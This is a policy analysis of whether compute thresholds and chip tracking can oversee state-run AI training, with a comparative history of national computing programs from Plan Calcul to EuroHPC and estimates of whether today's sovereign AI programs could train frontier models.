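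Those internet-based runs are growing but remain small. INTELLECT-1, which Ball cites as evidence that such training works, had 10 billion parameters and was trained on about a trillion tokens in late 2024, using roughly 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Covenant-72B, from March 2026, had 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. By the same formula, its training took nearly 5 × 10^23 FLOP, eight times as much but only a twentieth of the EU threshold.

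A state program would more realistically link a few national computers, perhaps in allied countries. This would not avoid the EU duty, because the provider has to count all the compute used for the model, wherever the work took place. Biden's order required cluster reports only for machines in a single data center, so a linked system could have avoided them. Linking would also make checking harder, since each country's operator would see only part of the run and might not know its total size.

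### Is compute the wrong basis for domestic rules?

Dean Ball, a policy researcher, accepts that frontier AI needs large amounts of compute and that governments can see hardware more easily than software. But he argues that compute is a poor basis for domestic rules, because governments have so far mainly used compute controls to keep AI from rivals, and denying compute to their own economies would make no sense. He adds that chips that monitored how people used AI would need something like a back door, which hackers could exploit and governments could use for surveillance.

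Ball sees two problems with thresholds. A threshold that identifies the frontier today will cover smaller firms in a few years, and some of them may be unable to afford compliance. Developers also change their models almost weekly, so it is hard to say when one model ends and another begins. Ball would instead regulate the company, including its research practices, its security and all its models, whether or not it sells them.

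The EU's experience supports part of this criticism. In 2025 France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local firms, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation. In April 2026 it had not committed to doing so, although tens of models were about to pass the 10^25 FLOP threshold (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

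A higher threshold would spare small companies from reporting, but it would also exclude more training runs on state computers. A run on Isambard-AI or ABCI 3.0 would take well over a year to reach a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and few developers would devote a machine to one model for that long.

Defenders of compute thresholds reply that the thresholds are only a first filter. A regulator can't test every model, and training compute is one of the few things a developer can estimate before the model exists. The EU uses its threshold this way. A provider whose model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP can argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are comparable. The Commission could in principle have designated DeepSeek-V3 despite its low training compute.

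The filter works only if someone acts on its results. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* that, according to an internal document from February 2026, the Commission had given low priority to the criteria for designating such models. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the compute threshold among that year's priorities, but the threshold was still 10^25 in July. The Commission also can't designate a model it doesn't know about. It can learn about commercial models from their publicity, but a ministry may keep its model secret.

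Ball's case for regulating the company is fairly strong for private developers, because a regulator can demand documents and question staff, but it is harder to apply to a government. He proposes that developers volunteer for certification by private bodies in return for protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of models. A state-owned company that sells models abroad might want that protection, but a ministry that trains a model for its own use has no customers, so it would have little reason to volunteer.

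## What past national computing programs achieved and how long they took

Gaps in the rules for state-run computers matter more if governments can build powerful machines quickly. Governments have tried since the 1960s. Some spent a decade or more on computers that few people outside the program wanted, while others had a useful machine within three years, usually because they bought the processors abroad.

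Several of the programs tried to create a national computer industry, which is the closest parallel to China's effort to make its own AI chips. India and China also built machines after the United States refused to sell them the ones they wanted. More recent European programs mostly aimed to own infrastructure that runs on standard equipment, as most sovereign AI programs do now.

### Programs to build a computer industry

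France's Plan Calcul began partly because the United States blocked the export of a computer. The French atomic energy commission (CEA) wanted one of the large computers that US companies announced in 1964, but the US government refused an export license in May 1965, according to *Les supercalculateurs* (Mounier-Kuhn, 2013). In late 1966 President de Gaulle's government set up an office for computing policy and a company, the Compagnie Internationale pour l'Informatique (CII).

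CII did little to solve the CEA's problem. It focused mainly on medium-sized business computers, and its plans for a very large machine stayed vague. The CEA got its computer through diplomacy instead. In October 1966 France and the United States agreed to lift the embargo for the CEA's civilian side, which acquired a CDC 6600, then the fastest computer in the world, a year later. The embargo on the CEA's weapons division remained.

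CII quickly had products to sell because their designs were largely American. Its early 10070 was a Sigma 7 from the American company SDS, according to PATSTEC, a French scientific heritage program. The Iris 50 followed in 1968, with a processor CII developed from another SDS design (Wikipedia's *CII Iris 50*). CII's most powerful model, the Iris 80, came out in 1971 and sold about a hundred units. Wikipedia's *CII Iris 80* ranks it with IBM's 360/75 and 360/85, but Mounier-Kuhn puts it at the level of the smaller 360/60.

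CII grew with heavy government support, according to a 1975 French Senate committee report. Its share of the French market rose from 3% in 1967 to 12% in 1974, and its staff grew from 3,200 to 8,500. Public aid to computing over the same period came to about 1.4 billion francs, excluding 1969, which the report does not list. The government was also CII's best customer. In January 1975, CII machines made up 34% of the state administration's computers by value, twice their share four years earlier.

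IBM still had 36%, and some state bodies resisted the change. Mounier-Kuhn's *Staying with IBM, Shunning National Champions* describes air defense officers who kept their IBM systems by arguing that a switch would endanger national security. Civilian air traffic controllers had to move to CII's incompatible machines.

In 1974 the French Senate committee described CII's finances as very difficult, despite good technical and commercial results. A European alliance with Siemens and Philips then failed, and in May 1975 the government announced that CII would merge with Honeywell-Bull, the Paris-based subsidiary of an American company. Time described the merger as France abandoning a chimera.

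The merger was expensive too. According to unconfirmed figures in the 1975 Senate report, the state would pay about 2.3 billion francs for shares, subsidies and CII's remaining costs, and would place public orders worth another 4 billion. The 2.3 billion francs exceeded all the aid listed for the previous years. The committee blamed officials who had neglected the commercial side of the business. *Plan Calcul* (2022), a history based on the program's archives, concludes that the French state became funder, entrepreneur and client, which it had hoped to avoid.

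The Soviet Union chose to copy the IBM 360, a family of computers that could all run the same programs. The Soviet version is known as ES EVM, the Unified System or Ryad. Planners hoped a proven design would save development time and let them use IBM's large library of software.

The program's start date is unclear. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, wrote that a senior Soviet scientist had leaked the decision almost ten years earlier, but the official history dates it to December 1969. Levin's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part II)* describes practical work on the machines in 1967 and 1968.

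The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* (1973) found the program at least three years behind schedule. In 1967 a leading Soviet scientist had estimated its cost at 10 billion rubles, or $13.8 billion at the official exchange rate, compared with about $5 billion for the IBM system it copied. The official rate probably overvalued the ruble, so the real difference may have been smaller. Soviet sources said 300,000 people worked on the program in the USSR and Eastern Europe, compared with about 172,000 in the entire US computer industry.

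The ES-1020, one of the smaller models, reportedly reached its first customers in early 1972. When the Soviet Union and its partners officially unveiled the series in May 1973, very little of the equipment on display worked, according to Holland. The CIA thought Moscow had hoped to make 3,000 to 5,000 machines a year by 1975 but would probably make only a few hundred. Factories lacked integrated circuits and magnetic disks, and no single authority coordinated the work. The Minsk plant kept making the older Minsk-32, which was about as powerful as the ES-1020 and cost roughly half as much.

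Western experts judged that Soviet bloc programmers took about as long to copy IBM's operating systems as IBM had taken to write them, according to the CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980). Engineers also seem to have tried to reuse IBM's microcode, the lowest level of a computer's instructions, on circuits that ran at different speeds. The first ES-1020 computers may have failed for this reason.

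The program also depended on Western machinery to make parts such as circuit boards. Western export controls slowed these purchases but did not stop them. The CIA estimated that the Soviet bloc was about seven years behind the West in the mid-1970s. The agency expected that in the late 1980s the bloc would be using computers comparable to Western models of the early 1970s, a lag of around 15 years.

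The CIA was judging a rival on incomplete information, but *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers* (1978), an academic survey, also called the machines backward by Western and Japanese standards. The survey still considered them technologically, politically and economically important, and they became the Soviet bloc's standard computers. According to the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family*, an intergovernmental commission approved plans for a fourth series in May 1987, a few years before the Soviet Union collapsed.

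Japan's Fifth Generation project tried to get ahead of IBM by inventing a different kind of computer. Its machines were meant to work mainly by drawing logical conclusions from stored facts, using many processors at once. Given that Kyoto is in Japan and Japan is in Asia, such a machine would infer that Kyoto is in Asia. The Japanese government spent about ¥54 billion on the project over 11 years from 1982, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing*. That was about $417 million, by the conversion in Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993).

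The *R&D History of the FGCS Project* describes how the engineers started with single-processor machines and moved on to parallel ones. A workstation for logic programs was running by about 1984. The final machines, which came near the end of the project, had up to 512 processors and met the target of 100 million inferences per second, according to an *Evaluation Report*.

Few customers wanted such a machine, since ordinary workstations were getting faster every year and could run many other programs. Bibel (1992) wrote in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* that by an economist's standard the project would be "a total failure", because its economic impact so far was probably close to zero. But he thought this was the wrong way to judge basic research and expected large benefits in the long run.

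*Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* (Treleaven, 1992) called the project a major success for its influence on software research and on how governments organized joint projects. A New York Times article that Watkins reproduces counted the training of hundreds or perhaps thousands of engineers as a benefit.

Britain responded to Japan's announcement with the Alvey program, which began in 1983. The government contributed £200 million and industry £150 million (Elektor's *Computers of tomorrow* (1986)). Alvey paid companies and universities to do research together and did not aim to build a single national computer. Margaret Thatcher's government disliked subsidies for anything close to a product, so the work had to be "pre-competitive".

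Georghiou (2018), in *To every thing there is a season*, looked back on the official evaluation of Britain's Alvey program, which he helped write. The evaluation found that Alvey had largely met its technical aims and created a large community of researchers, but few firms were willing or able to exploit the results. Leading participants such as GEC and Plessey kept losing ground to competitors. One project stalled because its contract required British hardware that was far inferior to the American alternative.

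Alvey's director, Oakley, reached a similar verdict in *Look Back in Alvey*. He argued that support for research cannot create an industry without good conditions for investment, and he blamed Britain's high interest rates. A minister told Parliament in April 1988 that Alvey had no follow-up, though some smaller research funding continued (Hansard (1988)).

### Programs that followed a refusal

India's PARAM project was much smaller and had a narrower aim. In the 1980s India wanted American Cray supercomputers for research and weather forecasting, but the US government allowed only a less powerful model than India had asked for and limited its use. India set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing in 1988 to build its own supercomputers. Accounts of the first three-year budget range from 300 to 375 million rupees, or very roughly $20–27 million at the time.

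The center met its deadline and unveiled the PARAM 8000 in 1991. The largest version had a peak speed of about 10^9 FLOP per second. The Japanese NEC SX-3 could reach about 22 times that speed, but PARAM was good enough for many scientific jobs. Its engineers didn't have to design a chip because they connected a large number of transputers, British processors designed to work in groups. A 2020 machine in the same series, PARAM Siddhi-AI, used Nvidia chips.

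China's response to an American ban looks much more impressive. In February 2015 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to a Chinese military university and three supercomputing centers, which it linked to nuclear weapons work. The restrictions stopped a planned Intel-chip upgrade to Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest supercomputer. Sixteen months later, in June 2016, China unveiled Sunway TaihuLight, which was almost three times as fast and used Chinese processors.

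Those 16 months understate how long TaihuLight took to develop, because it was the result of about ten years of work on processors. Chinese engineers had been developing Sunway processors since about 2006, and in 2011 a computer called Sunway BlueLight was running on more than 8,000 of them. The ban did not start the TaihuLight project, and the center in Wuxi that housed the machine was not one of the restricted centers. TaihuLight's network chips reportedly came from Mellanox, an Israeli company.

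The upgraded Tianhe-2 is a better test of how quickly China could replace a banned part. Its engineers swapped the Intel accelerators, the chips that did most of the calculation, for a Chinese chip called the Matrix-2000. They finished about three years after the ban, more than two years behind schedule. The military university had already designed processors, including some in the first Tianhe-2. The upgraded machine still used Intel main processors. It entered the June 2018 TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, at about half the speed of the new American leader, Summit.

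The TOP500 ranks machines by how fast they solve a large set of linear equations, a task that suited TaihuLight. On another standard test, which depends more on moving data to and from memory, TaihuLight was slower than both the older Tianhe-2 and Japan's K computer from 2011. A government that builds for a ranking can get a machine that is less useful for other work. AI training also needs fast memory, so TaihuLight's TOP500 rank does not show that China could then have made a competitive AI chip.

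### Programs to own infrastructure

France returned to national computing with Andromède, a plan for cloud services that would keep French data out of American hands. The government had wanted one company, but the partners quarreled, so it backed two, which started in September 2012. Orange and Thales were the main private owners of Cloudwatt, and SFR and Bull were the main private owners of Numergy. Each company was to have €225 million in capital, a third of it from the state.

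The French companies Cloudwatt and Numergy had more trouble finding customers, even in government, than with the technology. Both used ordinary servers, and Cloudwatt ran on open-source software. But they were competing with Amazon, which had been renting out virtual servers since 2006 and offered more services at falling prices. Orange bought out its partners in Cloudwatt in 2015, and SFR took over Numergy soon afterwards. Cloudwatt closed in early 2020. The plan had left out OVH, an established French hosting company that is still in business.

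Gaia-X, which Germany and France announced in 2019, is an association that writes common rules and labels for cloud services so that customers can compare them and move data between them. It owns no data centers, though people often describe it as a European cloud. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Huawei joined, and the French cloud company Scaleway left in 2021 over the influence of foreign members. Gaia-X has had some effect on standards but has added no computing capacity.

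EuroHPC has done much better at producing machines. The European Union set it up in late 2018, when the EU had none of the world's ten fastest supercomputers. Its first machine, Vega in Slovenia, opened in April 2021, and LUMI in Finland ranked third in the world a year later. Germany opened JUPITER in September 2025, three years after EuroHPC picked the site and less than two years after it signed the main contract. In November 2025 JUPITER reached 10^18 FLOP per second on the TOP500 test, about 55% of the speed of the American leader, El Capitan. JUPITER cost around €500 million, including six years of operation.

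JUPITER gets nearly all its computing power from imported chips, mainly Nvidia's, even though its builder, Eviden, descends from the company that absorbed CII in the 1970s. A smaller part of the machine was meant to use Rhea1, a European processor that grew out of an EU program from 2018. Rhea1 was years late and still not in the machine when JUPITER opened.

### What separated success from failure

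The table compares the programs. China's time to a first machine depends on whether it is counted from the ban or from the earlier work on processors.

| Program | Trigger | Budget | Time from decision to first useful machine | Imported parts | Compared with the best machine of the day | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan Calcul, France | US refusal and IBM's dominance | About 1.4 billion francs of aid, then 2.3 billion for the merger | 2 years | American designs | Medium-sized by choice | Merged with Honeywell-Bull |
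| ES EVM, Soviet bloc | Need for data processing | 10 billion rubles (estimate) | 2 to 8 years, depending on the start date | Western production machinery | About 7 years behind in the mid-1970s | Became the bloc's standard, then ended with the Soviet system |
| Fifth Generation, Japan | Wish to lead in a new kind of computing | ¥54 billion | 2 years for a workstation, about 10 for the parallel machines | Japanese-built machines | Very fast at logic, hard to compare | Ended with few products |
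| Alvey, Britain | Japan's project | £350 million | No national machine planned | Some projects had to use British hardware | Not applicable | Ended without a follow-up |
| PARAM, India | US limits on Cray sales | 300–375 million rupees | 3 years | British processors | About 1/22 of the NEC SX-3's peak speed | Series continues |
| Sunway TaihuLight, China | National supercomputing plans | 1.8 billion yuan | 16 months after the ban, 10 years after processor work began | Network chips, reportedly | Fastest in 2016 | Led the TOP500 for two years |
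| Upgraded Tianhe-2, China | US chip ban | Not published | About 3 years after the ban | Intel main processors | Half the leader's speed in 2018 | Completed late |
| Andromède, France | Wish for French clouds | €450 million planned, a third from the state | About 3 years | Standard servers | Far behind Amazon | Absorbed or closed by 2020 |
| Gaia-X, Europe | Dependence on foreign clouds | Member fees and public grants | No machine planned | Not applicable | Not applicable | Sets rules and labels |
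| EuroHPC, Europe | No EU machine in the top ten | About €500 million for JUPITER | 2.5 years for Vega, 7 for JUPITER | Nvidia and other US chips | JUPITER at 55% of the leader's speed | In service |

Buying processors gave past programs their clearest advantage. India and EuroHPC bought theirs and had machines in about three years, while the Fifth Generation's parallel machines and the Sunway processors took about ten years to reach their best results. The same difference appeared within JUPITER, where the purchased chips worked before the European one arrived. Copying existing machines was more like designing new ones than buying processors, because the Soviet bloc still had to develop its own factories, circuits and much of its software.

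The quick route also creates the license and sales records that chip tracking relies on. A state that wants to avoid them has to design and manufacture its own chips, which has taken about a decade even for countries with strong engineers. Outsiders may not notice the work during that decade, though, and the result can look sudden to them, as TaihuLight did.

Steady demand helped, but it could not make up for a weak product. CII came to supply a third of the French administration's computers but still needed subsidies. Soviet planners could order factories to make new machines, but buyers had good reason to prefer the cheaper Minsk-32. The French clouds had public shareholders but no reliable public orders. EuroHPC had an easier start because European scientists already competed for time on supercomputers and had software ready to run.

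Programs also did better when they had a user who knew what the machine was for. The CEA wanted a particular kind of computer for its calculations and had one within a year after the embargo was lifted. The Fifth Generation's planners hoped that uses for logic machines would follow. In Alvey, the academics were very critical of the companies that were supposed to turn their research into products. A military or intelligence agency that wants to train its own AI model would probably know what it needs and have a steady budget, so the history of commercial failures may not reassure a regulator worried about that kind of program.

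Whether a national program reached the frontier probably depended most on how fast private companies were moving. IBM introduced its next series, the 370, before the Soviet copies of the 360 reached customers. Amazon kept adding services while the French clouds looked for their first clients. In scientific supercomputing, governments pay for most of the largest machines, so China and EuroHPC were mainly competing with other public programs.

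Frontier AI is different because companies lead the field. In 2024, xAI installed about 100,000 Nvidia chips at its Colossus data center in roughly four months. Europe's JUPITER supercomputer opened a year later with about a quarter as many. Past programs suggest that a state can obtain a useful AI computer in two or three years, but they give much less reason to expect that state to keep up with the leading companies.

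### How far the comparison holds

Ten programs are too few for reliable statistics, and the sample is skewed because historians and journalists write more about expensive failures and sudden surprises than about routine purchases. National weather services, for example, have bought supercomputers every few years for decades, usually without much trouble, but few people would call that a national computing program. Including such purchases would make governments look more competent and much faster.

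The programs had different aims, which also makes their success hard to compare. Alvey was never asked to build a national computer, so not building one doesn't count as a failure. Treleaven and Bibel assessed the same Japanese project in the same month, and their verdicts depended on whether they counted scientific influence or sales. For compute-based oversight, a program might matter even if it sold nothing, as long as it gave the state a machine it could use without outsiders monitoring it.

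Starting dates are almost as uncertain. The Soviet Union took about eight years to make its first deliveries if it decided on the IBM design in 1964, but a little over two if the official date of December 1969 is right. Budgets are just as hard to compare, because some paid for one machine and others supported a whole industry.

AI chips are also easier to use than most of the hardware in these programs, because governments can buy them as ready-made systems such as Nvidia's AI factories. The best historical parallel may be the CEA's purchase of the CDC 6600, for which the license was the main obstacle and which went through the year after the embargo ended. If so, the times in the table overstate how long today's buyers would need, although a large AI data center also needs far more electricity than any of these machines did.

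The public record of national computing programs is incomplete. China reportedly had two supercomputers capable of more than 10^18 FLOP per second by 2021, a year before an American machine officially reached that speed. China submitted neither to the TOP500 ranking, and outsiders learned about them mostly from scientific papers and conference talks.

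## How large today's programs are and how soon they could matter

Most national AI computing programs have tens of thousands of chips or fewer, while the leading AI developers each use the equivalent of roughly a million. Governments have promised far more, and if their plans hold, two Gulf programs could be large enough by 2028 to train a model on the scale of today's frontier models. Their effect on oversight depends on how much of that capacity is built and who runs it.

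### Promises and deliveries

The promises in this table come from government and company announcements. Public information about deliveries is patchy, so a program marked "unclear" may already have some compute running.

| Program | Announced | Promised | Running or ordered | Operator | Chip supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI factories | 2024 | 19 sites | About 24,000 H100-equivalents in JUPITER, the largest | Public computing centers | Mainly Nvidia and AMD |
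| EU AI gigafactories | 2025 | 220,000 H100-equivalents, later 600,000 | None | Industry-led groups | Bidders choose |
| UK AI Research Resource | 2023 | 20 times its capacity by 2030 | About 5,400 chips in Isambard-AI, plus the smaller Dawn | Universities | Mainly Nvidia |
| IndiaAI Mission | 2024 | 10,000 chips at first | 34,381 chips on offer | 14 cloud companies | Mainly Nvidia |
| South Korea | 2025 | About 260,000 chips, 50,000 of them for the state | 13,000 ordered for the state in 2025; number running unclear | Naver, Kakao, NHN and others | Nvidia |
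| Japan's ABCI 3.0 | 2024 | 6,128 chips | 6,128 chips | National research institute | Nvidia |
| Canada's compute strategy | 2024 | Up to C$2 billion of funding | Unclear | Universities and companies | Mainly Nvidia |
| Humain, Saudi Arabia | 2025 | Up to 600,000 chips | 18,000 ordered; number running unclear | Humain | Mainly Nvidia |
| Stargate UAE | 2025 | 1 gigawatt (GW) on a 5 GW campus | First 200 megawatts due in 2026; status unclear | OpenAI and Oracle | Nvidia |

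India passed its first target easily, although its figure counts chips that companies offer through the program, and some may be idle. Official statements elsewhere can count machines before they are delivered. In July 2026, EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) listed the French supercomputer Alice Recoque among the machines EuroHPC JU had already deployed. Four months later, EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) said the machine would arrive in 2027.

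Planned computing capacity can far exceed working capacity, as the EU's gigafactories show. Under EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026), four medium-sized sites would each start with at least 25,000 H100-equivalents and grow to 75,000. Three larger sites would each start with at least 40,000 and grow to 100,000. At full size, the seven sites together would have 25 times the capacity of JUPITER, an existing EU supercomputer.

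Each of the EU's seven planned AI gigafactories would cost at least €4–5 billion. The EU has budgeted a total of €1 billion for their first phase, which member states must at least match. It could contribute as much as €4 billion more for the expansion, depending on its next long-term budget, which starts in 2028. Stan (2026) pointed out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* that only about €1 billion of the advertised €30 billion was committed and that the chips would still come from America.

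In October 2026, the EU moved the bidding deadline for its AI gigafactories from November 12 to December 3 after receiving no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). A lack of bids three weeks before the deadline is weak evidence of a problem, since bidders often wait until the last few days. The next delay is stronger evidence. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) gives bidders for the medium-sized sites until February 4, 2027, so that governments can finish their budget procedures and commit their share. If EuroHPC still picks the winners in early 2027, the first sites should open by about the second half of 2028.

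Private-sector groups would own and run the gigafactories, and governments would buy computing time. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) describes this public money as guaranteed demand. This arrangement keeps the operator separate from its government customer, as customer checks require. A public governance body would also monitor the types of users at each site and how the operator checks their eligibility. Foreign regulators would learn less, because the tender requires operators to keep usage data in the EU and protect it from foreign legal demands.

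The tender also asks operators to try to provide computing power in one undivided block for very large jobs, such as training a foundation model. A European government could therefore use much of a site for its own model without owning any chips.

The United States has a government program too. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which directs the Energy Department to use its laboratories' supercomputers and data to build AI for science. A month earlier, the department had announced Solstice, a machine with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips for Argonne National Laboratory. Its computing power equals that of about 230,000 H100s, slightly more than the minimum for all seven gigafactories in their first phase. Neither the Chip Security Act nor California's SB 53 would cover Solstice.

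### Compared with the leading developers

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers used at the end of 2025 for research, training and running their models. OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI laboratory about 1 million, and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) 615,000. Even at full size, the seven gigafactories together could have slightly less compute than SpaceXAI had then.

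Some of these figures are uncertain. DeepMind's estimate could be from 1 million to 2.5 million, because it is unclear how Google divides its chips among DeepMind, cloud customers and other work. OpenAI's is more certain because the company disclosed that its data centers had a capacity of 1.9 GW.

OpenAI's compute has roughly quadrupled each year, and at that rate it would reach about 7 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. A state would not need all of that to train a similar model, since about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to running its products. But the final training run is only part of the rest, and Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to other research and experiments.

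The spending gap is also very large. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), worldwide investment in AI chips and data centers is approaching $1 trillion a year, and OpenAI alone planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that, by Bloomberg's count, the five hyperscalers had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, including leases of up to 30 years. The whole gigafactory program, including private money, comes to about 1% of those commitments.

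### Which programs could train a frontier model

The largest training runs in mid-2026 probably took about 2 × 10^27 FLOP. Suppose a state wants to finish one within six months, or 1.56 × 10^7 seconds, at the usual 40% utilization rate. The number of H100-equivalents it needs is:

(2 × 10^27) / (1.56 × 10^7 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 320,000

A skilled team that trained with 8-bit numbers might manage with half as many, about 160,000.

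None of the programs in the table clearly passes that test today. JUPITER has 24,000 H100-equivalents, Humain's known order equals about 41,000, and India's chips are spread over 14 companies. Stargate UAE may be an exception. If it gets as much computing power per megawatt as OpenAI's data centers did in 2025, its first 200 megawatts would power about 180,000 H100-equivalents. But OpenAI and Oracle are due to run the site, so the Emirati government could not simply train its own model there.

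By the end of 2028, two national programs outside the United States could pass the test if their plans hold. A full gigawatt at Stargate UAE would supply about 920,000 H100-equivalents. Humain's 600,000 chips would supply about 1.4 million if each matched a Blackwell and Humain connected enough of them. South Korea's 260,000 chips would be enough in total, but the government's 50,000 would equal only about 115,000 H100s. Solstice, the U.S. program, would also pass with 8-bit training, bringing the total to three if the United States is included.

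The frontier will probably have advanced by then. If training compute keeps doubling every six months, the largest runs in mid-2028 will use about 3.2 × 10^28 FLOP. A developer would need 2.6 to 5 million H100-equivalents to finish one in six months. Of the projects in the table, only the complete 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi would have that many. On this estimate, no program is likely to match the 2028 frontier.

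Regulators may still care about a state that reaches the 2026 level two years late. A model that is dangerous today would not become harmless when a company trained a better one, although defenses might improve in the meantime. Better algorithms should also let the state get more from the same number of chips.

These counts leave out China, whose government publishes little about its own clusters, and they depend on a rough estimate of the largest training runs. Doubling that estimate would exclude Solstice, but the two Gulf programs would still be included if they met their targets.

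### What slows construction

A government with money still has to compete for chips. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project about Europe's future in AI, says chipmakers are already working near maximum capacity. A new state order therefore mostly takes chips from another buyer. Hourly GPU rental prices rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI.

Electricity can take longer to arrange than chips. If they drew power at the same rate as Amazon's cluster, servers with 320,000 H100s would need about 400 megawatts before cooling, though newer chips do more work per watt. The Future Society's *What compute on European soil might buy Europe* (2026) lists grid connections, permits, shortages of skilled workers and public opposition among the limits in Europe.

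Governments can sometimes build infrastructure quickly. Anton Leicht, a policy researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, notes in *The Moonshot* (2026) that Germany built liquefied natural gas terminals within ten months during the 2022 energy crisis. But few governments treat AI computing as an emergency.

Renting compute would be faster than building a data center. Anthropic has agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 alone has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, almost enough for the six-month run calculated above. A rich government could in principle make a similar deal, but a private cloud company would know who the customer was and roughly how much compute it used. Renting would therefore expose the state to more oversight than building would.

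Skilled engineers may be harder to get than chips. Leicht estimates that a serious state project would need about 3,000 technical staff and 150 senior researchers, many of them from leading AI companies. The project would have to match the value of the company shares they gave up by leaving. He puts pay and related costs at about $65 billion over four years. These are rough guesses, but Meta has shown that pay for such staff can be very high.

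AI agents now do much of the work inside leading companies, so a new laboratory would also need access to its rivals' best models. Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models to develop competing ones. A state laboratory might have to start with weaker agents, which would slow its efforts to catch up.

### How often projects run into trouble

The best broad evidence on delays comes from the 775 projects that Richardson and colleagues studied. The overall rate of reported setbacks was 12%, which includes projects that had difficulty finding customers. Rates varied widely by country, with 36% in Russia, 30% in Malaysia and Pakistan, 25% in France and 10% in India.

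Political and regulatory problems were among the most common causes, along with shortages of money, energy, skilled workers and chips. Russia had many kinds of problems, while environmental rules repeatedly delayed projects in the Netherlands.

The country figures are based on small numbers of projects. The study's table includes any country with more than ten projects and at least three reports of setbacks, so Russia's 36% could mean as few as 4 out of 11 projects. The ranking may also partly reflect how freely the local press reports failures.

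The true rate of setbacks is probably higher than the reported 12%. A government that announces a data center has little reason to announce that work on it has stopped. Some planned projects in the sample were also too new to have missed a deadline. If half of 100 projects were too new to be late, 12 setbacks among the other 50 would be a rate of 24%.

### What governments want the capacity for

In *Datacenter Delusions*, written in 2025, Leicht described four goals that a country could set for its own compute:

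| | Specialized | General |
|---|---|---|
| Running models | Handle sensitive or urgent tasks at home | Meet all domestic demand for AI |
| Training models | Build narrow models, often with confidential data | Build frontier models |

Each goal calls for a different kind of data center. An agency that runs AI on secret files needs strong security and perhaps fairly few chips. A country that wants to meet all its domestic demand needs many more chips but can use older ones for much of the work. It also has to keep paying for them, because it can't stockpile AI output for a crisis as it can oil. Training narrow models may take only a small number of the newest chips, while frontier training takes a huge number and a team that very few organizations have assembled.

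A country could also become what Leicht calls an "AI oil power", which rents out enough compute to influence the world market. He thought the UAE was the most likely candidate, and that its chip deal could at best give it 5–10% of the world's compute. He added that in a severe US-China conflict, such a state could threaten to change sides and take its chips with it.

Leicht mainly complained that most governments had not chosen any of these goals. Many projects aimed for 100,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents within 18 to 24 months, without matching plans for security, training or demand. He thought this was not enough compute to gain a useful share of the market, and that governments should not buy so much without a clear purpose.

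A year and a half later, the criticism looks partly right. Most of the programs in the table are far below 100,000 H100-equivalents, so he may have overestimated how quickly governments would move. He also expected the gigafactories and a larger French buildout to reach about 2% of world supply in early 2027, but at that point EuroHPC will at best be choosing who builds the gigafactories.

Some governments have modest plans. The EuroHPC JU tender divides the public's computing time between tools for building models and ready-made AI services for public offices and small companies. Britain's Sovereign AI Fund, which started in April 2026, offers startups up to 1 million GPU hours. On H100s, that is about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is enough to train a specialized model but only about a seventh of the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

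If a vague plan leaves a data center half empty, the effect on oversight is mixed. The data center is less worrying than a busy one, but its owner may accept customers that a fully booked operator would turn away, and the government could later use the spare capacity to train a large model. Clear plans for narrow training could be more worrying than their size suggests. Leicht expects military and security agencies to be among those that want such training, and the EU exempts purely military AI from its rules.

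### The case for a frontier project without the United States

Leicht later took the most ambitious of the four goals more seriously. On June 12, 2026, a US export-control order made Anthropic cut off non-American users from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most capable models, days after their release. Leicht argued that the order's motive was domestic cybersecurity and that US allies had lost access almost by accident, so other governments could not prevent a repeat by behaving well.

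The argument for a frontier project assumes that the United States will remain unreliable and that the best models will give their owners a decisive economic and military advantage. If both assumptions are true, countries outside the United States and China need a frontier model of their own, whatever the cost.

He put the project's cost at about $500 billion over four years. The EU, Canada and Australia could start it, and Britain, Japan and South Korea could join later. It would need about 3 million Blackwell-class chips, equivalent to roughly 7 million H100s, or more than 11 times the minimum for the gigafactories at full size. Until its data centers were ready, the project would rent chips and take over government-owned supercomputers.

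The United States could block the chip sales. Leicht suggests that the members could respond by threatening to withhold things that American chip companies need, such as ASML's lithography machines. Nvidia would then have a strong reason to lobby Washington to allow the sales. He calls this a highly risky bet because it would use up much of the members' bargaining power.

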